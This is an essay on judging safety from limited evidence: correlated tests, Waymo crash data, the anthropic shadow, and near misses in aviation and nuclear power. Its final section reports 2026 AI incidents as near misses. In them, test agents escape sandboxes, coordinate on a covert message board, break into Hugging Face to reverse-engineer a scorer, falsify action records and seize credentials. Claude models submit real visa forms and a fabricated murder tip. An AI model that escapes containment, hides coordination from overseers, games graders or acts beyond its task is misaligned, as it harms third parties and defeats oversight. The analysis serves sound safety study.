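A thousand tests provide less evidence if they all resemble each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model in which one failure can make another more likely on the next test. In the extreme case, where every test must have the same result as the first, a thousand clean tests provide exactly as much evidence as one. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is then 95 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if the tests are independent. If failures come in runs of ten on average, a thousand clean tests provide roughly as much evidence as a hundred independent ones, and the bound is about 3 per cent.

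Failures cluster in practice. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when the weather suddenly changes, and an error can corrupt a program's memory and cause further errors. Developers who test a chatbot with a thousand rewordings of one question should expect its failures to cluster too.

A clean record can even count against a system if its tests may not be independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that unless assessors are confident enough before testing, good results will eventually *reduce* their confidence. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system fails, on average, once in 10,000 independent tests. The assessor gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the tests are all effectively the same and the system has a 1 in 100 chance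 of failing them all. If the first explanation were right, 100,000 tests should have produced about ten failures. Under the second, a clean record had a 99 per cent probability, so after 100,000 clean tests the assessor should be more than 99 per cent sure that the second is right. A few scattered failures would have been more reassuring, because they would have shown that the tests differed from each other.

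### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have the best record of any AI system for trying out these methods, because companies can count the miles driven and compare the cars with human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

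By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It was adding millions of miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. But the calculation requires that nobody died over that distance, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

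Less severe crashes are much more common, so the evidence about them is much better. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on those counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

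| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is so far below 58 that luck cannot explain the difference. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, which it reports as a 100 per cent reduction in both. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the rule of three puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, against 0.15 for human drivers. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives a bound of 0.35. The human rate there is 0.22, so Waymo's cars could be worse than human drivers in Atlanta and still have had no serious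 crashes.

These are Waymo's figures about its own product, although it publishes the data and its methods have been peer reviewed. One possible weakness is that Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The comparison includes only 64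 driverless crashes, and the results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company other than Waymo. American rules require companies to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only one that reports its mileage voluntarily.

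Waymo has driven enough miles to establish that its cars injure people less often than average human drivers do on the city streets where it operates. How the cars compare on motorways or in snow is still unknown, because the comparison leaves out motorways and these cities get hardly any snow. The human average also includes people who were drunk or half asleep, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. People seldom report collisions that change a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, which make up 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, so there is no reliable human figure to compare these with.

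Waymo cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes as evidence about deaths, but these are a different kind of evidence from miles on the road. The record is even weaker for a failure that would affect every car at once, such as a faulty software update. Exposure to that risk should be measured by the number of updates, and Waymo has released far fewer updates than it has driven miles. People who worry about catastrophic AI failure mostly have this sort of event in mind, where one fault in a model causes failures everywhere the model is used at the same time.

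### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's own clean record is also hard to learn from because, as Bostrom noted in 2002, nobody could have observed a record that included human extinction. He developed the point with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), arguing that people who use the past to estimate the risk of extinction will tend to underestimate it.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of being hit by a large asteroid during some period. Nine in ten impacts kill everyone on the planet. On average, 500 planets escape, 450 are hit and lose all their inhabitants, and 50 are hit but have survivors. That leaves scientists on 550 planets, only 50 of which have a crater. If the scientists took the frequency of craters as the risk of an impact, they would estimate it at about 9 per cent instead of 50. If every impact killed everyone, no surviving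 scientists would find a crater, however high the risk.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that there are catastrophes nobody could discover in their own past, but disagrees that this biases estimates based on the historical record. Extending the example shows why someone might agree with Thomas. Suppose there is also a safer region of 1,000 planets, where the chance of an impact is 10 per cent, and the scientists do not know which region they are in. In the safer region 900 planets escape, compared with 500 in the dangerous one, so scientists who find no crater should favour the safer region by 9 to 5.

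If impacts were harmless, the same 900 and 500 planets would have no crater, and the odds would still be 9 to 5. Making impacts deadly only removes planets that were hit, and these scientists are not on one of those. Scientists who do find a crater should favour the dangerous region by 5 to 1, whether impacts are deadly or harmless. The earlier figure of 9 per cent is a correct average over the survivors, but it does not account for the dangerous region having fewer survivors.

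Believers in the shadow can reply that scientists should take their own existence for granted rather than treat it as evidence. The scientists would then compare only the surviving planets. Of these, 91 per cent of those in the dangerous region and 99 per cent of those in the safer one have no crater. The odds in favour of the safer region fall from 9:5 to about 1.09:1, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the scientists live there. If every impact were fatal, it would be no evidence.

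Thomas's conclusion seems better. Someone who has survived many rounds of Russian roulette could not have observed losing, but still has good reason to suspect the gun is empty. The case for taking our existence for granted is also weaker with AI than with ancient asteroids, because almost everyone alive today was born before the first powerful AI systems, just as the player was alive before the first round.

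Rejecting the anthropic shadow argument lets a clean record count as ordinary evidence, but for catastrophic AI failure that evidence is weak. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the world has had nearly four years of widely used chatbots without a catastrophe. If each year counts as one independent trial, four clean years put the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual chance of a catastrophe at about 53 per cent. Hardly anybody thinks the risk is that high, but their lower estimates have to come from something other than the clean record. The years are not equal trials either, since the most capable models have been in use for only a few months.

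## Near misses and precursors as evidence

A failure-free record treats every day without a disaster the same, even though a disaster may have come very close on some of those days. If two airliners almost collide but land safely, the record shows two ordinary flights. Safety engineers study near misses and precursors to try to recover the information that such a record leaves out.

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. A precursor is an event that is an early step on a known path to an accident. Many events are both, such as an airliner crossing a runway just before another one lands on it. People can call an event a near miss if they believe it could have ended badly, but to call it a precursor they must be able to describe the remaining steps to the accident. A backup generator's failure in a monthly test is a precursor of a core melt, even though nobody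 at the plant was in danger that day. The British Airways flight through volcanic ash was a near miss from a cause that pilots' training had not covered.

### From precursors to an accident rate

Engineers can turn precursors into an estimate of risk if they know how often each type happens and how likely it is to go on to an accident:

R = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

The accident rate R is the sum of λp over all listed types of precursor. For each type, λ is its rate per unit of exposure and p is its escalation probability, the chance that one event of that type ends in an accident. This formula is correct only if every path to an accident starts with exactly one of the listed types.

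The table applies the formula to an imaginary airline network.

| Precursor | Rate per million flights (λ) | Escalation probability (p) | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft enters a runway already in use | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.030 |
| Aircraft descends too low on approach | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.050 |
| Fire warning in flight | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Total | 85 | | 0.085 |

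The total risk is one accident in about 12 million flights. Low approaches make up 6 per cent of the precursors but 59 per cent of the risk. A manager who tracked only the number of precursors would mostly be tracking fire warnings, which add very little to the risk.

Over 10 million flights, the network would record about 300 runway errors, enough to estimate their rate, λ, to within about 11 per cent. It would probably record no runway collisions. With no collisions in 300 errors, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the escalation probability, p, which is ten times the value in the table.

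An accident rate can be estimated by multiplying *λ*, the rate of precursors, by *p*, the probability that a precursor becomes an accident. If an airline has had *n* precursors and *a* accidents in *N* flights, it estimates *λ* as *n/N* and *p* as *a/n*. The precursors cancel out when these are multiplied, leaving *a/N*, the ordinary accident rate. To learn anything new about its accident rate, the airline has to take *p* from a larger record, such as that of all the world's airlines, or calculate it from a model it trusts. It must then assume that *p* is the same for its own crews and aircraft. Road engineers have tried to infer *p* from how close vehicles come to colliding. An unprecedented failure has no past accidents anywhere from which to estimate *p*, which makes it hard to say how much risk the AI incidents of 2026 imply.

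### NASA's confidential reports

In September 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance to land and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA has run since 1976.

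Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that would identify the people involved, put the reports in a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and the agency has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

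Evidence from a British train company suggests that this reluctance matters. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, found that the company took drivers off driving duties after they had passed three red signals without permission. Of the company's investigations of such cases, 22 per cent had too little detail for her to identify the causes, compared with under 4 per cent for incidents that drivers had reported voluntarily to a confidential scheme. However, she interviewed the confidential reporters herself, which probably explains some of the difference.

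Voluntary reports do not show how often a problem occurs. If reports of a runway error double, the error may have become twice as common, or a recent crash may have made pilots more willing to report it. NASA, which collects these reports, does not know how many similar events go unreported and warns against using report counts to measure how common a problem is. The reports are much better for finding hazards, since a single detailed report can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch.

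### The nuclear regulator's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better count because it requires plants to report certain events and knows how long each reactor has run. In 1978, a panel reviewing Rasmussen's study recommended that the commission search operating experience for the beginnings of accidents. The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year. For each event, analysts work out the *conditional core-damage probability*, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had gone wrong.

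They start with a risk model of the plant, update it to reflect what failed, and recalculate the probability of an accident. Suppose the household water heater from the 1963 fault tree overheats and the relief valve opens as it should. The probability of overheating becomes 1 because it happened, but the valve keeps its usual 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking, so the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting the tank. Suppose instead that nothing overheats, but an inspector finds that the valve was stuck for a month. The heater has about a 3 in 100 chance of overheating in a year, so the chance of a burst during that month was about 1 in 400.

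The commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The programme estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of a core melt over a year.

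Analysts can add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the number of reactor-years to estimate how often cores melt. Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka did an early version of this in 1982, using events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with Rasmussen's median of 0.05. But their events included Three Mile Island. That one melt in a little over 400 reactor-years gives a rate of about 2.4 per 1,000 on its own, so their estimate was close to a plain count of accidents.

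American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. Even the lowest rate in the 1982 range would have produced about seven. The estimate may have been too high, but operators also made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the later record is a poor test of the risk in the 1970s.

The programme takes its escalation probabilities from the same sort of model whose missing branches worried Weinberg. Sometimes an event reveals a missing branch, but somebody then has to act on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so when the crew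 at Three Mile Island faced the same fault and made the same mistake 18 months later.

### Heinrich's ratio and Texas City

Managers without a risk model have often relied on the simpler idea that reducing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion. Many drew this conclusion from the work of Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry. In 1931 he estimated that out of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury.

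Other researchers obtained different ratios. Wright describes a later study in which Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. These ratios are averages over many kinds of work, so they cannot be used to predict what will happen if a company prevents only some kinds of accident. Heinrich's ratio replaces the separate values of p in the precursor formula with one overall value. If the imaginary airline network eliminated false fire warnings, it would have far fewer precursors but almost the same risk.

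The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, written with two co-authors, rejected the popular interpretation. Handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for almost none of the temporary disabilities but 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent total disabilities. Wright replied that these figures concern how severe different types of accident are, and that a harmless electrical accident may still have the same causes as a fatal one. She is right, but the figures show that a falling total of injuries may be a poor guide to the risk of death.

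The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the best-known example of this mistake. Operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, both found that BP had relied too heavily on injury rates as a sign that the refinery was safe. Those rates mostly measure falls, burns and strained backs, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves without making a tower any less likely to overfill.

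The refinery did have relevant precursors. The board identified eight earlier releases from the same vent system since 1994, several of which formed flammable clouds near the ground. These releases were a known step toward an explosion and lacked only a source of ignition, so counting them would have been far more informative than counting injuries.

Injury counts can still help predict ordinary deaths at work. Wright cites figures from the international oil industry in which deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with injuries serious enough to cause absence, and 0.47 with injuries that only restricted the work someone could do. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) The figures are rough because the companies defined these categories differently.

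### Airlines' incidents and passenger deaths

Minor airline incidents and crashes both involve aircraft in operation, so their rates might seem likely to be related. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in a Flight Safety Foundation article, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major US jet airline, they compared the rate of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996 with a passenger's risk of death on a randomly chosen flight.

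| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Every correlation is negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have lower death risks. The negative correlation was strongest for serious accidents, where a positive one would be most plausible. Barnett and Wang noted a similar pattern over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. They concluded that non-fatal events did not help measure an airline's current safety, though safety professionals should still learn from each one.

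The comparison involved too few airlines and fatal crashes to show that incidents make flying safer. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant. Barnett and Wang also found that the long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between them from 1987 to 1996, and that chance could explain the differences in their records. USAir's death risk in that decade was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about five times lower. Since past deaths are such a poor guide to an airline's future safety, it is not surprising that incidents correlate only weakly with deaths.

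The precursor formula suggests other reasons why a relationship might not appear. A careful airline may report more of its incidents, which raises its apparent λ. It may also have better crews, who stop more incidents from becoming crashes, which lowers its p. Barnett and Wang similarly objected to the idea that chance alone decides whether an event becomes fatal. The study is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incidents, but it cannot show whether a particular type of incident is a precursor of a crash.

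### Whether near misses have the same causes as accidents

People who collect near misses usually assume that near misses and accidents have the same causes, which researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Wright tested it on 240 incidents at the British train company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage and 198 were near misses. She read the reports, assigned causes to the incidents from a list of 21, making 750 assignments in all, and compared each cause's share across the three levels of severity.

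Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly: training, procedures and errors due to lack of knowledge. All three had a larger share in the incidents that killed or injured people than in the near misses. Wright concluded that her results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

That seems a fair description, but a statistical test can fail to detect a difference when there are too few cases, and Wright had only 17 harmful incidents to divide among 21 causes. She also used a strict standard of significance to avoid false alarms from making many comparisons. When she grouped the causes into four broad categories, she found no significant difference in any of them, but two would have differed significantly by the usual 5 per cent standard. A strict standard is normally cautious, but here it favours the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts no difference.

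The three differences may not be real either. The company investigated deaths and injuries through formal inquiries with witnesses and experts, but for many near misses it had only a driver's account. A formal inquiry is more likely to uncover poor training or a faulty procedure. Wright tried to allow for this by comparing each cause's share rather than its count, but that does not help if shallow investigations consistently miss the same kinds of cause. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later study of trains passing red signals in the Netherlands, found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

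The two studies support using near misses to find the causes of ordinary railway accidents, but they cannot establish that a kind of accident that has never happened would have the causes investigators suspect.

### Learning from near misses in practice

Airlines do not learn equally from all their near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied this in US commercial aviation in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, using the International Civil Aviation Organization's broad definition of a near miss. According to Georgetown University, that definition covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation".

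Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) describes research that found airlines learned from near misses of kinds that had already led to accidents, such as fires on board and ice on the wings. Airlines paid less attention to kinds that had not yet led to an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be stationary. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, recommended that airlines look again at frequent events that the industry had once considered unacceptable.

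What the airlines did is understandable, because they receive far more reports than they can investigate, and past accidents show which types are likely to escalate. But as a result, even the industry that Madsen considers the most attentive to near misses learns from them mainly where it already has an accident record. It learns least about unprecedented failures, for which near misses would be most valuable.

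Near misses can also make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's mission had succeeded, some that it had escaped failure by luck, and some that it had failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, but differently after the failure.

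In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same is true outside the laboratory, giving managers accurate probabilities may not be enough to keep them cautious.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 fits this pattern. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. Yet even if foam had struck the shuttle on all 112 earlier flights, by the rule of three the risk could still have been nearly 3 per cent per flight, which is very high.

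How people describe a near miss affects their response to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms threatening an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Leaders also seem to affect whether an organisation recognises near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study by Madsen and others of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project.

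### Learning from samples of one or fewer

The best argument for taking near misses seriously comes from *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), in which James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how an organisation can learn when the events it most needs to understand have happened once or never. They argued that any actual outcome is only one of several that the same circumstances could have produced. An airline that investigates its single crash but ignores a hundred near-collisions therefore loses most of what it could learn about the process behind them all.

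"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) suggests two ways to learn more from limited experience. An organisation can examine each event in more detail, with several people interpreting it from different points of view, instead of recording only whether it was a success or failure. It can also study events that nearly happened ("near-histories") and construct hypothetical histories of what might have happened if some detail had been different.

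A near miss is ambiguous evidence. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence that collisions are a real danger, but also that pilots can avoid them. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers think a certain fault has either a 10 or a 50 per cent chance of destroying an aircraft, and consider the two equally likely, so the average is 30 per cent. If the fault occurs and the aircraft survives, the 10 per cent figure becomes more plausible, and the average falls to about 24 per cent. But if the engineers had thought the fault very rare, they might also conclude that it is ten times as common as they had believed. Their estimate of the overall risk would then be about eight times what it was, even though they now think each fault is less likely to destroy the aircraft.

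Crews and managers who already know how common a fault is have less reason to be alarmed by another harmless case. Before the Columbia accident, NASA already knew that foam often came off, so each safe landing was some evidence, though weak, that the shuttle could withstand it. NASA gave this evidence far too much weight.

March, Sproull and Tamuz also noted that an organisation can agree on an interpretation that is wrong. This is especially serious for hypothetical histories, because nobody can observe whether a slightly later turn would have caused a collision. People who already believe a technology is dangerous will tend to imagine more disasters than people who trust it. Their argument is a good reason to investigate near misses closely, but it does not establish how likely those near misses were to become accidents.

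### The four functions of an accident record

Near misses are most useful for discovering what could cause an accident. The United crew's encounter with the mountain and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse each exposed the cause of a fatal or very costly accident before it happened. In both cases, the people who later had the accident were never told what had been learned, so organisations also need a dependable way to share what they find.

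Near misses can partly replace accidents for testing whether a fix works. If the imaginary airline network installed new runway lights and its runway errors fell from 30 to 10 per million flights, the chance of a drop that large by luck would be about 1 in 45,000. Getting the same evidence from collisions would take around a thousand times as many flights. This works only if the lights do not change the probability that an error escalates into a collision. Pilots who trust the lights may look out of the window less, which would make each remaining error more likely to end in a collision.

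Near misses are more useful for showing that a prediction is overconfident than for confirming that a system is safe. The disabled shutdown relays at the West German reactor were strong evidence against General Electric's very low estimate of the odds, even though no accident had happened. But finding no such faults would not have shown that the estimate was right.

Near misses are least useful for estimating how often disasters will happen, because that requires knowing both how often near misses occur and how often they would end in disaster. In aviation and nuclear power, long records or detailed models can sometimes supply those numbers. For a failure that has never happened, a near miss may be a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but it gives little indication of how much to raise it.

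## The AI incidents of 2026 read as near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. (An agent is a model that works through a multi-step task using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Other developers then searched their own records and found similar events, some of them months old. Loss of control over an AI system has no accident record, so these events are the closest thing it has to near misses.

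### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no connection to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

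The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software. Others found it and began leaving their own notes. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both problems. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

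The service crashed on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not yet understand what the board had been for. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and reported no sign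 of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and a day later its staff worked out that the attackers were probably the company's own agents.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

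The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they rarely gave up. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

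Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while a few refused. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions, all small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed with the investigators on which questions they would answer, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

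OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible.

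These changes respond to causes the investigation found, but there is little evidence yet that they work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from this incident, so the monitors should do well on it. An incident of a different kind would be a better test.

### What other developers found

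Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts in July. That month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had found break-ins by Claude models at three real organisations, going back to April. The break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly.

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious events. In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing restrictions on data. The company wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

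*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one group of cases in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department counted 20 applications, all incomplete, and processed none of them.

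Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, but accounts disagree about the year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives 2025, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives 2026. Anthropic found the cases in late September 2026, so it had missed them for either a few weeks or more than a year.

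In another case, a Claude model came across a website that collected tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of a suspect and submitted it on 18 July. A spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Google and Meta have reported similar incidents, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unplanned ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, an outside laboratory, found that agents, probably also from OpenAI, had tried and failed to attack the Education Department's site.

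Known incidents rose quickly after July, but this is weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often, because developers had only just started looking. Anthropic has not published a total (Sky TG24, *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto*, 2026), and any total would also depend on how minor an event it chose to include.

### Small accidents, near misses and precursors

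These events differ in how much harm they did and in what they might have led to.

| Event | Harm outside the developer | Classification | Possible larger failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board, May to July | No known serious harm | Precursor | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Stolen credentials and data, cost of repairs | Small accident, partial precursor | Agents that their operator cannot stop |
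| Claude models' break-ins at three organisations | Unauthorised access | Small accident | The same |
| Visa applications | Almost none | Mild near miss | An agent that damages a vital system while supposedly practising |
| False murder tip | None beyond a filtered message | Near miss | False information that misleads an investigation |

The first message board is the clearest precursor because we now know what followed. Agents learned to communicate, reached the internet and took over a shared service, and a few weeks later they used the same abilities against Hugging Face. The message board incident resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, where people saw the start of an accident but the warning did not reach those who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs.

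The break-in itself is harder to classify. It was a real but small accident for Hugging Face. Anyone who calls it a precursor of a catastrophe has to describe the steps that remained. On one possible path, an agent escapes its sandbox, gains access to outside systems, keeps that access when its operator tries to shut it down, and then uses it to do enormous damage. The agents completed the first two steps but not the third, although they took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July before responders removed them.

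There is no sign that the agents wanted to do the fourth. An agent whose only aim is to pass a test has little reason to cause a disaster, which is a good argument for treating the break-in as only a security failure. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. People who worry about loss of control have long expected capable systems to seek such resources, whatever their original aim.

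The visa applications had a more ordinary cause. The practice system was broken, so a model acted on a real system during an exercise. The same mistake could be deadly if the real system were a power grid. The false tip may have come from a similar confusion. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

### The missing escalation probability

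The precursor formula can't be applied to the events of 2026 because nobody knows the probability that such an event leads to a catastrophe.

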